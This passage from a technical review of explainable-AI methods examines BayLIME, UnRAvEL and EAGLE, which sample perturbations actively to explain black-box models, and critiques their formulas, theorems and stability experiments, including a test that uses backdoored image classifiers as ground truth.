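Slack and colleagues also tested how much an explanation changes after a small change in the input, and reported that their methods improved stability by 53% on average over LIME and KernelSHAP. Most of the gain probably comes from the number of samples or how they were selected, because the Bayesian fit gives the same coefficients as LIME on the same samples. In later comparisons of repeated runs on tabular data, BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME.

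*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence on the effect of the fit. The two groups developed BayLIME and BayesLIME independently, despite the similar names. BayLIME also uses Bayesian linear regression, but its purpose is to bring in outside knowledge about the coefficients. It draws perturbations as LIME does and has no rule for selecting them.

The user can supply a prior mean $\mu_0$ for the coefficients and a precision $\lambda$ that expresses confidence in it. For a single standardised feature and a constant sample weight $c$, the estimate after $n$ queries is approximately

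$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha cn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha cn}{\lambda+\alpha cn}\,\hat\beta_{\text{data}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the precision of the black box's answers around the line, and $\hat\beta_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary weighted estimate. With $\lambda/\alpha=20$, $c=1$ and 100 queries, the prior contributes 17% of the answer. With $\lambda/\alpha=200$, it contributes 67%. BayLIME can take all three settings from the user, estimate only $\alpha$ from the data, or start from a prior mean of zero and estimate both precisions.

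Zhao and colleagues ran LIME and BayLIME 200 times on instances from a dataset of Boston house prices and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 perturbations, and BayLIME without prior knowledge was indistinguishable from LIME. Informative priors, taken from LIME's average coefficients on similar instances, made BayLIME's rankings more consistent and its explanations less sensitive to the kernel width.

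Better agreement is unsurprising when every run includes the same prior. If $\lambda$ were large enough, BayLIME would return $\mu_0$ every time, regardless of the black box. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is evidence that users shouldn't discard without a reason.

Zhao and colleagues' test with planted backdoors shows that even an inaccurate prior can help. A backdoor is a small pattern that an attacker trains an image classifier to respond to, so the right explanation for an attacked image is known. They took their prior from NeuralCleanse, a program that tries to reconstruct such patterns, and measured the overlap between each explanation and the true pattern on a scale from 0 to 1.

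| Method | Overlap, BadNet | Overlap, TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME alone | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME, combining the two | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME improved slightly on LIME in both cases. For BadNet, NeuralCleanse's reconstructions did not overlap the true pattern at all, but in the example Zhao and colleagues show, the reconstruction lay very close to it. A prior pointing to a distant part of the image would presumably have made the explanation worse.

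## UnRAvEL: adding distance and Gaussian-process uncertainty in one score

BayesLIME's focused sampling assumes that the black box is roughly linear and ignores a candidate's weight when scoring it. UnRAvEL (Uncertainty driven Robust Active Learning Based Locally Faithful Explanations) instead uses a Gaussian process surrogate, which can follow curves, and scores each candidate by the surrogate's uncertainty there minus the candidate's distance. Saini and Prasad argue that this removes the need for a kernel width.

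### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process treats the outputs at all possible inputs as jointly normal random variables. A common choice of covariance function is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_{j}\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Bigr)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the output before any queries. The length-scale $\ell_j$ is roughly how far feature $j$ has to move before the output can change much. With $\ell=0.5$, outputs half a unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and outputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.14.

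After $n$ noise-free queries with answers $y$, the output at any point $x$ has a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu_n(x)=k_n(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}K^{-1}k_n(x)$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances between the queried points, and $k_n(x)$ contains those between $x$ and the queried points. The standard deviation $\sigma_n$ is zero at every queried point and never exceeds $s$.

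The formula for the variance, like the one for BayesLIME's $V$, does not include the answers. They can still affect UnRAvEL's choices, because the program refits the Gaussian process after each query and may learn new length-scales. For example, if the output hardly changes with $u_2$, the fit should give $u_2$ a long length-scale, so moving in that direction adds little uncertainty.

### The score and the loop

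Saini and Prasad call their acquisition function Faithful Uncertainty Reduction. The next query is the point with the highest value of

$$\alpha_n(x)=-\Bigl\lVert x-x_0-\frac{\bar\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\log n}\Bigr\rVert_2+\sigma_n(x)$$

The first term is the negative distance from a randomly shifted copy of the instance. Here $\varepsilon$ is drawn from $N(0,1)$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the features in the training data. Dividing by $\log n$ makes the shift smaller as queries accumulate. The second term favours points where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is still high.

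The method works as follows:

1. Query the instance and fit the process to the answer.
2. Restrict the search to a box that extends one training-data standard deviation either side of the instance in each feature.
3. Find the point in the box with the highest score, query it, and refit the process.
4. Repeat step 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then calculate the importance of each feature from the samples or from the fitted process.

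An optimiser searches the whole box, so there is no random candidate pool. This is slow. Chugh and colleagues measured 68 to 102 seconds per explanation on COMPAS.

### Why the score needs a distance term

Saini and Prasad compared their score with two standard rules on the Forrester function, the wavy one-dimensional test function from the first section. Pure uncertainty reduction uses $\sigma_n(x)$ alone, so its queries spread out, and most of the information they gain concerns regions that a local explanation doesn't need. The rule is better suited to learning the whole function. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* explains that choosing queries greedily achieves at least a constant fraction of the greatest possible information gain about the function, and that for a Gaussian process with constant noise, the greedy choice is the most uncertain point.

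The upper confidence bound, $\mu_n(x)+\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(x)$, adds the predicted output to a multiple of the uncertainty. It comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest or lowest value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. On the Forrester function, sampling with this bound explored at first, then settled on the optimum. In the toy example, samples would tend to move towards larger $u_1$, where the positive class is more likely, although a high output does not make a point useful for an explanation. This could take them across the boundary if the instance is on the negative side, but they would tend to move further from the boundary if it is already on the positive side.

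With the distance term, the queries stayed near the instance, and by the twentieth round they coincided with it.

Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Locally Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations Using Gaussian Processes*, describe a related method, BO-LIME, that uses optimisation rules like the upper confidence bound without a distance term. Only the search box keeps its samples local, and in the experiments this box extended 0.05 standard deviations either side of the instance.

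### The first query in the toy example

Suppose the process has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the same length-scale $\ell$ for both features, and the only query so far is a noise-free one at the instance. Without the random shift, the score of a point at distance $r$ is

$$\alpha(r)=-r+\sqrt{1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}}$$

The table shows where this score is highest. (The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.)

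| Length-scale $\ell$ | Distance of the next query |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

Close to the instance, the uncertainty rises by about $1/\ell$ per unit of distance, while the distance penalty rises by 1. If $\ell$ is 1 or more, moving away never improves the score, so the method would query the instance again. A noise-free black box would return the same output, which would add no information to the Gaussian process, and the next round would select the instance again.

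Whatever the length-scale, this first new query is at most half a unit from the instance. Later queries are at most one unit away. Uncertainty cannot exceed 1, so any point farther away has a negative score, which is worse than the instance's score of zero.

The search box also excludes the decision boundary, since it covers $u_1$ from −1 to 1 and the boundary is at 1.5. Probabilities inside the box range from 0.007 to 0.27, so every query returns the negative class. If the black box returned only labels, the Gaussian process could not tell the features apart. Widening the box would not help much, because the score would still rule out distant points unless the random shift was large.

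These results agree with the objection of Chugh and colleagues that UnRAvEL can bias its sample by repeatedly selecting points close to the instance.

### Adding quantities in different units

This happens because the score adds two quantities in different units. Distance is in units of the features, here standard deviations, while uncertainty is in units of the black box's output. With a prior standard deviation of $s$, the sampler leaves the instance only when $s>\ell$, so the choice depends on the units of the output.

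Suppose $\ell=1$ and the program converts the toy probabilities to percentages. The prior standard deviation rises from 1 to 100, although the black box and the explanation problem have not changed. The distance penalty is now negligible, so the next query moves from the instance to a corner of the search box, 1.41 units away. Switching a house-price model's output from thousands of dollars to dollars could have the same effect.

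Standardising the outputs first would remove the dependence on units, but the score would still treat one standard deviation of output as equal to one unit of distance, which is arbitrary. The score would also favour exploration less as features are added. Changing each of 30 features by half a standard deviation gives a distance of 2.7, but the uncertainty still cannot exceed 1.

The claim to have removed the kernel width is therefore only partly right, because the ratio of $s$ to $\ell$ now controls how local the samples are, and the user doesn't see it. The length-scale at which the method stops leaving the instance also depends on the covariance function. Saini and Prasad mainly used Matérn functions, which allow rougher curves than the squared exponential. This length-scale is 1 for the squared exponential, and about 1.3 and 1.7 for the common 5/2 and 3/2 versions of the Matérn function.

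Multiplying uncertainty by a proximity weight would avoid the problem with units, because changing the output's units would multiply every score by the same number. Another option is to derive the preference for nearby points from the Gaussian process's predictive equations, as Gramacy and Apley (2013) do in *Local Gaussian process approximation for large computer experiments*. Their local sampling rules judge a nearby point by how much it improves the local prediction, so no separate distance penalty is needed.

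### What the random shift does

The shift stops the method from querying the instance forever. The count $n$ presumably starts at 2, because $\log n$ is zero at $n=1$. With standardised features, the shift's standard deviation is 1.44 at $n=2$, 0.43 at $n=10$ and 0.22 at $n=100$, and halving it again would take 10,000 queries. Saini and Prasad say that sampling converges on the instance and then stops, but their algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the shift shrinks too slowly to vanish in a typical run.

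When $\ell$ is 1 or more, the shift alone determines the queries, and the active-learning part of the method has no influence. Whatever the earlier queries were, $\sigma_n$ changes by at most $1/\ell$ per unit of distance, so the best point is always the shifted instance, provided it lies inside the box. If each feature has its own random shift, the result resembles GLIME-Gauss with slowly shrinking noise.

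As printed, however, $\varepsilon$ is a single number, so it shifts every feature by the same amount. In the toy example, almost all the queries would then have $u_1=u_2$. A linear surrogate fitted to them could not separate the two features, and a ridge penalty would give the irrelevant $u_2$ the same coefficient as $u_1$. The code may well avoid this by drawing a separate number for each feature.

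### Two ways to calculate importance

A Gaussian process has no coefficients, so Saini and Prasad offer two ways to obtain an explanation. One is automatic relevance determination (ARD), which uses $1/\ell_j$ as the importance of feature $j$, where $\ell_j$ is the feature's length-scale. The idea is that a short length-scale means the output changes quickly with that feature. These scores are always positive, so they cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

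The UnRAvEL paper cites *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) for the ARD approach, but that paper argues against using length-scales to rank features. The data determine the ratio of the length-scales to $s$ better than the length-scales themselves, which makes the scores noisy. ARD also overrates features with curved effects. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) similarly warns that a short length-scale may indicate strong relevance or only a nonlinear effect, which may be small.

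Paananen and colleagues demonstrated the bias with a sum of eight sine curves, one per feature. They scaled the curves to contribute equal variance, but some were nearly straight over the range of the data and others were strongly curved. They fitted a Gaussian process to 300 points and averaged the results over 200 simulated datasets. With uniformly distributed inputs, ARD gave half of the features an importance close to zero, although all eight mattered equally.

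This is a serious weakness for local explanations because a smooth black box is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a feature with a strong linear effect can rank below one with a weak nonlinear effect. Paananen and colleagues propose measuring how much the Gaussian process's prediction changes when one feature moves slightly. With normally distributed errors and constant uncertainty, this measure becomes the slope of the predicted mean divided by the predictive standard deviation. They also show that it can be calculated at individual points, which would suit a local explanation better than the length-scales.

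The other approach, UnRAvEL-LIME, discards the Gaussian process after sampling and fits a sparse linear model to the sampled points. Its coefficients are signed and comparable with LIME's, but what they estimate depends on which points were selected using the score.

### The stability and image experiments

Saini and Prasad tested stability on three classification and two regression datasets. They allowed each method 100 samples, ran it 50 times on each of ten instances, and compared the top five features by Jaccard distance, where a lower distance means greater stability. One version of UnRAvEL used a Matérn covariance function and the other a linear one. The last column gives the expected distance between two random sets of five features, calculated for this report.

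| Dataset | Features | LIME | BayLIME | UnRAvEL, linear | UnRAvEL, Matérn | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 22 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.499 | 0.146 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 0.295 | 0.90 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 0.77 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.462 | 0.539 | 0.75 |
| Body fat | 14 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.503 | 0.701 | 0.77 |

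The Matérn version was much more stable than LIME on the three classification datasets. On both regression datasets it did worse than the linear version, and on body fat it was slightly less stable than LIME. The switch from classification to regression may not be the reason, because the black box also changed from a support vector classifier to an ensemble of trees.

LIME and BayLIME were only a little better than chance on most of the datasets, so they are weak baselines at this budget, a fiftieth of LIME's default. Comparing BayLIME with the linear version of UnRAvEL is more useful, because a Gaussian process with a linear covariance function is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression, which BayLIME also uses. UnRAvEL's distance was 0.12 to 0.24 lower on every dataset, which suggests that the choice of samples accounts for much of the improvement. In the later tests by Chugh and colleagues,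 however, UnRAvEL was less stable than LIME on all six datasets.

Saini and Prasad also fitted sparse linear models to the samples for two people in the income data, and the coefficients varied much less between runs than LIME's. Sampling in a smaller region may explain this. If the black box is smooth and noiseless, halving the samples' distance from the instance cuts the misfit caused by curvature to about a quarter. The error in the slope scales with that misfit divided by the distance, so it roughly halves. Random samples drawn close to the instance would have the same advantage.

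The image experiment used the ResNet-18 classifier on four ImageNet pictures: a Samoyed dog, an accordion, an electric guitar and a bullet train. The team divided each picture into 50 segments and compared UnRAvEL at 100 samples with LIME at 100 and at 10,000, and with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients to highlight important regions. They judged UnRAvEL's maps consistent with Grad-CAM's and with those from LIME's larger run, which would mean UnRAvEL needed a hundredth as many queries as LIME. But they compared the maps only by eye, on four pictures, and gave no numerical score. The abstract also claims better local fidelity than the baselines, but none of the experiments reports a measure of it.

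### What the regret theorem compares

The theorem adapts a result from *On Local Optimizers of Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization* (Kim and Choi, 2019). In Bayesian optimization, the regret of a query is the difference between the objective function's value at that point and its minimum. Kim and Choi asked how much worse a query could be if the program found a local rather than the global maximum of the acquisition function.

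Saini and Prasad use the same framework to compare UnRAvEL's query $x_l$ with the query $x_g$ of a global rule such as pure uncertainty reduction. The lowest value cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, which leaves the difference between the surrogate's values at the two queries. The last line of their proof states

$$P\bigl(\lvert f_e(x_g)-f_e(x_l)\rvert<\epsilon\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{D}{\eta_1}-\frac{(1-\beta_0)\gamma}{\eta_1}-\frac{M}{\eta_2}$$

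Here $f_e$ is the surrogate, $D$ is the expected distance between the global rule's query and the instance, $\gamma$ is the greatest distance across the search region, and $M$ limits how steep the surrogate can be. The probability that UnRAvEL queries the instance itself is $\beta_0$. The product $\eta_1\eta_2$ equals $\epsilon$ plus the difference between the surrogate's values at $x_g$ and at the instance.

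This bound does not limit the error of an explanation, because it includes neither the coefficients nor the difference between the surrogate and the black box. If the surrogate reproduced the toy classifier exactly, queries at (0, 0) and (0, 1) would have a regret difference of zero, since $u_2$ has no effect. Yet repeating the query at (0, 0) would provide no information about $u_2$, while querying (0, 1) would show that it doesn't matter. Other things being equal, the bound is strongest when $\beta_0=1$ and UnRAvEL only ever queries the instance, so no slope can be estimated.

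The proof also has a gap. It shows that the probability in question is no larger than a second probability, then derives a lower bound for the second. That bound need not hold for the original probability, so the proof does not establish even the theorem's limited comparison.

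## EAGLE: weighting expected information gain by proximity

UnRAvEL subtracts distance from uncertainty, so the balance between the two depends on the units of the black box's output. EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), which Chugh and colleagues proposed in 2026, multiplies uncertainty by a proximity weight. It uses the same Bayesian linear surrogate as BayesLIME and scores each candidate by how much a query there should reduce uncertainty about the coefficients.

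### From entropy to a score

Selecting data by the information they are expected to provide is an old idea. MacKay (1992) applied it to Bayesian models in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* and credited Lindley with using it to design experiments in 1956.

The amount of uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is higher the more widely a probability distribution spreads. For $d$ coefficients with a normal distribution and covariance $\sigma^2V$, the entropy is

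$$H=\tfrac12\log\bigl((2\pi e)^d\,\lvert\sigma^2V\rvert\bigr)$$

where the bars denote the determinant. The expected information gain of a candidate $z$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after querying $z$, taken over the answers that the surrogate considers possible.

A query at $z$ adds one row to the data, with weight $\pi(z)$. From the definition $V^{-1}=Z^{\top}WZ+I$, the updated matrix is

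$$V_{\text{new}}^{-1}=V^{-1}+\pi(z)\,zz^{\top}$$

The answer doesn't appear in this update, so there is nothing to average over. The noise scale cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other, which leaves $\tfrac12\log\lvert V\rvert-\tfrac12\log\lvert V_{\text{new}}\rvert$. The matrix determinant lemma, $\lvert A+uv^{\top}\rvert=\lvert A\rvert(1+v^{\top}A^{-1}u)$, then gives

$$\lvert V_{\text{new}}^{-1}\rvert=\lvert V^{-1}\rvert\,\bigl(1+\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz\bigr)$$

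and so the gain is

$$\text{gain}(z)=\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz\bigr)$$

The logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a program can rank them by $\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$ alone.

This derivation treats $\sigma^2$ as known, although the program has to estimate it. A model output far from the surrogate's prediction would raise the estimate, but under the surrogate's assumptions the expected size of that effect is the same for every candidate, so the ranking still holds.

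Under the surrogate, the variance of an answer at $z$ has two parts, $\sigma^2z^{\top}Vz$ from the uncertain coefficients and $\sigma^2/\pi(z)$ from misfit. EAGLE's score is the first part divided by the second, whereas BayesLIME's predictive variance adds the two and leaves out the candidate's weight $\pi(z)$.

### The selection loop

EAGLE follows the same loop as BayesLIME's focused sampling, and Chugh and colleagues ran both with 10 seeds, pools of 1,000 candidates, batches of 10 and a budget of 500 queries. They differ in how they select each batch. EAGLE scores each candidate by $\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$ and always queries the ten with the highest scores, so it doesn't need a temperature setting. The only randomness comes from the seeds and the candidate pools.

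The theory starts from a prior with $V=I$, while the experiments use a prior precision of $d$, so they start from $V=I/d$. Both priors rank the first candidates in the same order, but the stronger prior has more influence on later rounds and on the fit.

### The first queries in the toy example

Suppose the program starts from $V=I$ with no seeds. At distance $r$ from the instance, the score is

$$r^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

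The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks. The product peaks at $r=\sqrt2\,w$, which is 1.5 at the default width. The table gives the gain in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. (The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.)

| Distance | Weight in the fit | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
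| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3.7 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

A gain of 0.30 nats cuts the standard deviation of the coefficient in the queried direction by about a quarter. The candidate 3.7 units away, which BayesLIME's score would rank first, provides a twentieth of that gain. EAGLE therefore avoids querying distant points that have little effect on the fit.

EAGLE doesn't bring the samples especially close to the instance, though. Random draws from $N(0,I)$ lie 1.25 units away on average, while EAGLE scores candidates highest at a distance of 1.5. With $d$ features, the highest-scoring distance at the default width is $1.06\sqrt d$, while random draws typically lie about $\sqrt d$ away. The proximity weight excludes remote candidates, but candidates very near the instance score badly too because they provide little information about a slope.

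After a first query at (1.5, 0), repeating it would gain 0.19 nats, while a query at (0, 1.5) would gain 0.30. The score therefore moves the samples towards directions that earlier queries covered poorly.

Choosing ten candidates at once weakens this effect. After that first query, the ten highest-scoring candidates would all lie near (0, 1.5) or (0, −1.5), and together they would gain about 1.1 nats. Ten queries chosen one at a time would be split between the two features and gain 1.4 nats. The next batch would correct the imbalance, so little is lost over 49 rounds with two features, but the loss could be greater with many features. In *EAGLE*, a web page that summarises the method, Chugh, Prasad and Shah suggest replacing the top-ten rule with one that accounts for redundancy within a batch.

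### Where the origin lies

These calculations measure the coordinates of $z$ from the instance. This is necessary because $\pi(z)$ depends on the distance from the instance, while $z^{\top}Vz$ depends on the distance from the origin. If the two points differ, samples score higher for being far from the origin rather than far from the instance.

Chugh and colleagues standardise the features, which would put the origin at the data mean unless the code then subtracts the instance. Suppose the toy instance lies two standard deviations below the mean in $u_1$ and the program measures $z$ from the mean. With $V=I$, querying the instance itself would appear to gain 0.80 nats instead of zero. The best first query would be at $u_1=-0.80$, further from both the data mean and the decision boundary. The gain at (1.5, 0) would fall from 0.30 to 0.04.

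The origin also matters for the fit because the published surrogate, $z^{\top}\beta$, has no intercept, so it always predicts zero there. The resulting error is small at the toy instance, where $f$ is 0.05, but would be large where $f$ is 0.9. An implementation can correct this by subtracting the black box's output at the instance from all the other outputs, or by adding an intercept. Adding an intercept changes the score slightly. With $V=I$, the best distance for the first query falls from 1.5 to 1.12, because nearby samples help estimate the intercept.

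For images, LIME usually codes the original picture as a vector of ones and a picture with every patch hidden as the origin. If EAGLE uses the same coding, the unaltered picture has the highest possible score at the start. That is reasonable, because the black box's output for the unaltered picture is the value that all the surrogate's coefficients should add up to.

### The two crescents and the decision boundary

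Chugh and colleagues compare methods on the two crescents dataset, make_moons, in a figure with 100 samples per method. EAGLE's samples fall on both sides of the decision boundary. On their web page, Chugh and colleagues write that the first few queries map the shape of the local boundary.

But EAGLE's ranking, like BayesLIME's, doesn't depend on the black box's outputs, so it can't steer samples toward the decision boundary. The crescents lie close together, so a moderately wide spread of samples around most points will cross the boundary anyway.

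In the toy example, the ring of best candidates only just touches the boundary at (1.5, 0), so few of the queries would return the positive class. Halving the kernel width would shrink the ring's radius to 0.75, and almost no queries would return that class. A black box that returned only labels would then give EAGLE the same flat surface that it gives LIME.

A program can plan all 500 queries in advance, so it can send them to the black box in parallel. If it measures coordinates relative to the instance being explained, it could also reuse one well-chosen set of offsets for every instance. The method would then be perfectly stable on a deterministic black box, because each rerun would return the same explanation (a Jaccard similarity of 1), but the explanation would be no more accurate.

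### What the information bound proves

The first theoretical result limits how much information the queries can accumulate. If every perturbation has length at most 1 and the program starts from $V_0=I$, then after $t$ queries

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\pi(z_s)\,z_s^{\top}V_{s-1}z_s\ \le\ 2d\log\!\left(1+\frac td\right)$$

The proof adds up the changes in $\log\lvert V\rvert$ from one query to the next. Each change is at least half the corresponding score, so the sum of the scores is at most twice the total change. The total depends on the eigenvalues of $V_t^{-1}$, whose sum is at most $d+t$ because each query adds at most 1. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which gives the logarithm on the right-hand side.

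None of these steps uses EAGLE's selection rule. The result is an instance of the elliptical potential lemma, which *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) states as a standard result for any sequence of vectors of bounded length. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) also starts from arbitrary vectors. The same bound therefore holds for random samples and for 500 queries of a single point.

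The bound is also an upper limit, so it shows that returns must diminish for any method, but not that EAGLE gains information faster than random sampling. The previous section's guarantee for greedy selection would be more useful, since a linear surrogate is a special case of a Gaussian process. However, it doesn't directly apply to EAGLE, because it covers queries chosen one at a time from a fixed set of candidates, and EAGLE chooses batches of ten from changing pools.

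### The error bound

The second result concerns the accuracy of the coefficients. Chugh and colleagues assume that the black box's answers follow $y=z^{\top}\beta^*+\varepsilon$, where $\beta^*$ is the true explanation and the errors are independent and normal. They also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_s\pi(z_s)z_sz_s^{\top}$ is at least $\kappa t$. The constant $\kappa$ is the average information per query in the direction that the samples cover worst. The coefficients are then within $\nu$ of $\beta^*$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of queries of order

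$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,\nu^2}$$

The estimator printed in the theorem omits the sample weights, but the bound still holds with the weights restored. The proof treats the query positions as fixed while the errors vary, which is valid because the answers don't influence which points EAGLE queries.

The theorem assumes a linear black box, which is very restrictive. The toy classifier has no single $\beta^*$ because its slope varies. If a deterministic black box were linear, $d+1$ suitably spread queries would recover it exactly, and there would be little need for active learning. The theorem is most useful for a linear black box with noisy outputs, which is unusual in this field.

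The theorem also doesn't establish that EAGLE's samples satisfy the condition on $\kappa$. The score favours poorly covered directions, so the condition is plausible, but random sampling can satisfy it too. In the toy example, $\kappa$ is about 0.28 for random draws from $N(0,I)$, and no method can raise it above 0.41.

The claim that the number of queries grows linearly with the number of features is also doubtful. In the web page's example of a credit model with 20 features, the number of queries would scale with 20, not $20^2$. But if no perturbation is longer than 1, as the theory assumes, 500 queries provide a total information of at most 500, divided among $d$ directions. The worst-covered direction receives at most $500/d$, so $\kappa$ can't exceed $1/d$. With $\kappa = 1/d$, the formula gives a number of queries that grows with $d^2$. Longer perturbations would restore the linear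 growth, but they would break the assumption behind the first result.

According to the web page, EAGLE also shows exactly when to stop querying. The formula could give a stopping point only if the user knew $\kappa$, the noise level and the size of $\beta^*$. The algorithm runs until it has used the budget. BayesLIME's estimate of how many more queries are needed would be more practical.

### D-efficiency and the savings over BayesLIME

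Chugh and colleagues compare how quickly the methods reduce uncertainty, using D-efficiency, a measure from the theory of experimental design:

$$D_t=\left(\frac{\lvert V_0\rvert}{\lvert V_t\rvert}\right)^{1/d}$$

It compares the volume of the uncertainty before and after the queries, averaged over the $d$ directions. A value of 4 means that the variance of a coefficient has fallen to about a quarter. The earlier comparison used this measure on the Adult income data, where BayesLIME and BayLIME reached about two-thirds of EAGLE's value.

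They then recorded how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME's result with 500 queries. They did the same for the Comprehensive Consistency Metric (CCM) from *BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025). CCM falls when coefficients change sign or rank between runs, and Bora and colleagues attribute LIME's inconsistency to these two changes. *SLICE Stabilized LIME for Consistent Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) had already introduced a metric combining the same two properties.

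| Dataset | Queries to match D-efficiency | Saving | Queries to match CCM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 390 | 22% | 70 | 86% |
| German credit | 340 | 32% | 180 | 64% |
| Adult income | 310 | 38% | 240 | 52% |
| Magic telescope | 310 | 38% | 110 | 78% |
| MNIST digits | 380 | 24% | 60 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 390 | 22% | 200 | 60% |

EAGLE matched BayesLIME's D-efficiency on every instance tested. This is unsurprising, because EAGLE maximises information gain at each step, and the logarithm of D-efficiency is $2/d$ times the accumulated gain. Both quantities depend only on the positions and weights of the samples, not on the black box's outputs, so an experimenter could compare the methods on D-efficiency without a black box.

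Chugh and colleagues also note that D-efficiency rises linearly with the number of queries, and take this as confirmation of their logarithmic bound. Linear growth in D-efficiency does correspond to logarithmic growth in information, but random sampling also produces it, because each random query adds the same amount to $V^{-1}$ on average, so only the slope distinguishes one method from another.

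### How much room there is above random sampling

With coordinates measured from the instance, $\pi(z)\lVert z\rVert^2$ never exceeds $2w^2/e$, and the best design divides that amount equally among the $d$ directions. At the default width and starting from $V_0=I$, D-efficiency can therefore rise by at most 0.41 per query. Random draws from $N(0,I)$ raise it by $\bigl(w^2/(1+w^2)\bigr)^{d/2+1}$ per query.

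| Features | Random, per query | Maximum, per query | Fewest queries to match 500 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 339 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 453 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 481 |

With two features, the best possible saving is 32%, close to the savings Chugh and colleagues report. It falls to 9% with ten features and 4% with thirty, because random samples then already lie near the best distance. Random sampling is a fair substitute for BayesLIME here, since focused sampling gained little over it on this measure.

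The reported savings on Adult income, which has 14 features, are larger than this calculation allows, so the candidates there must have been spread or coded differently. The pool may have been closer to the instance. EAGLE would then choose the outermost candidates, which carry more information than typical ones. With ten features and half the usual spread, the top ten of 1,000 candidates would be almost twice as informative as a random ten. But drawing random samples more widely would give most of that advantage without any scoring.

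EAGLE should help more when random perturbations cover the features unevenly, for example when they rarely change one feature. Its score would then favour the few candidates in which that feature changes. Comparing EAGLE with random samples that have a well-chosen spread would separate this benefit from the effect of distance.

More precise coefficients alone don't explain the larger savings on CCM, since they would save about as many queries there as on D-efficiency. Part of the difference may come from how Chugh and colleagues measured the savings. They recorded the first point at which EAGLE matched BayesLIME's final value. CCM is a consistency score estimated from a few runs, so it fluctuates and can reach the target early by chance, then fall below it again. D-efficiency doesn't have this problem because it never falls as queries accumulate. EAGLE also failed to match BayesLIME's CCM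 in a small minority of instances.

Another possible reason is that EAGLE's samples lie at similar distances from the instance in every run. A linear model fitted to a nonlinear black box would then make similar errors each time, so repeated explanations would agree even if all of them were inaccurate.

### The sensitivity tests

Chugh and colleagues varied the pool size from 100 to 2,000 candidates and found little effect on either D-efficiency or CCM. The toy example suggests that this is because the score is nearly flat around its peak. When $V=I$, about a third of random draws from $N(0,I)$ score within 10% of the maximum, so even a pool of 100 contains plenty of good candidates. A user can therefore keep the pool small to save computing time.

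They also varied the prior precision $\lambda$ from $0.01d$ to $100d$ on the tabular data. CCM improved up to about $10d$ and then fell at $100d$ on COMPAS, Adult income and Magic. A stronger prior pulls all the coefficients towards zero, which at first suppresses random changes in rank. When the prior is too strong, the coefficients become so small that the features are hard to tell apart.

In this test, Chugh and colleagues report that D-efficiency rises with $\lambda$. By the published definition it should fall, because a stronger prior leaves less uncertainty for the queries to remove. It would rise if every $V_t$ were compared with the same fixed $V_0=I$, but then the prior itself would count as information gained. The main comparison can't have been calculated that way, because with 50 patches and $\lambda=50$, D-efficiency on ImageNet would be at least 50, while the reported value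 for BayesLIME is 2.4. So the test doesn't show that a stronger prior improves EAGLE's choice of samples.

For images, Chugh and colleagues varied the number of patches from 10 to 45 with a fixed budget of 500 queries. D-efficiency fell as the number of patches rose, as expected when more coefficients share the same budget. Above 20 patches, CCM levelled off on ImageNet but got worse on MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of detail in MNIST's 28 by 28 pixel images.

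### No measure of fidelity

None of these measures compares the surrogate's predictions with the black box's. The paper introduces EAGLE partly as a way to improve local fidelity, but its experiments cover stability, consistency, runtime and uncertainty reduction. The supplement adds A-efficiency, $\operatorname{tr}(V_0)/\operatorname{tr}(V_t)$, which measures the average variance of the coefficients and is more sensitive than D-efficiency to a single poorly estimated coefficient. After 500 queries, nearly every instance explained with EAGLE had a higher A-efficiency than the best instance explained with BayesLIME or BayLIME. This measure also depends only on $V$, so these uniform results are not independent evidence of better explanations.

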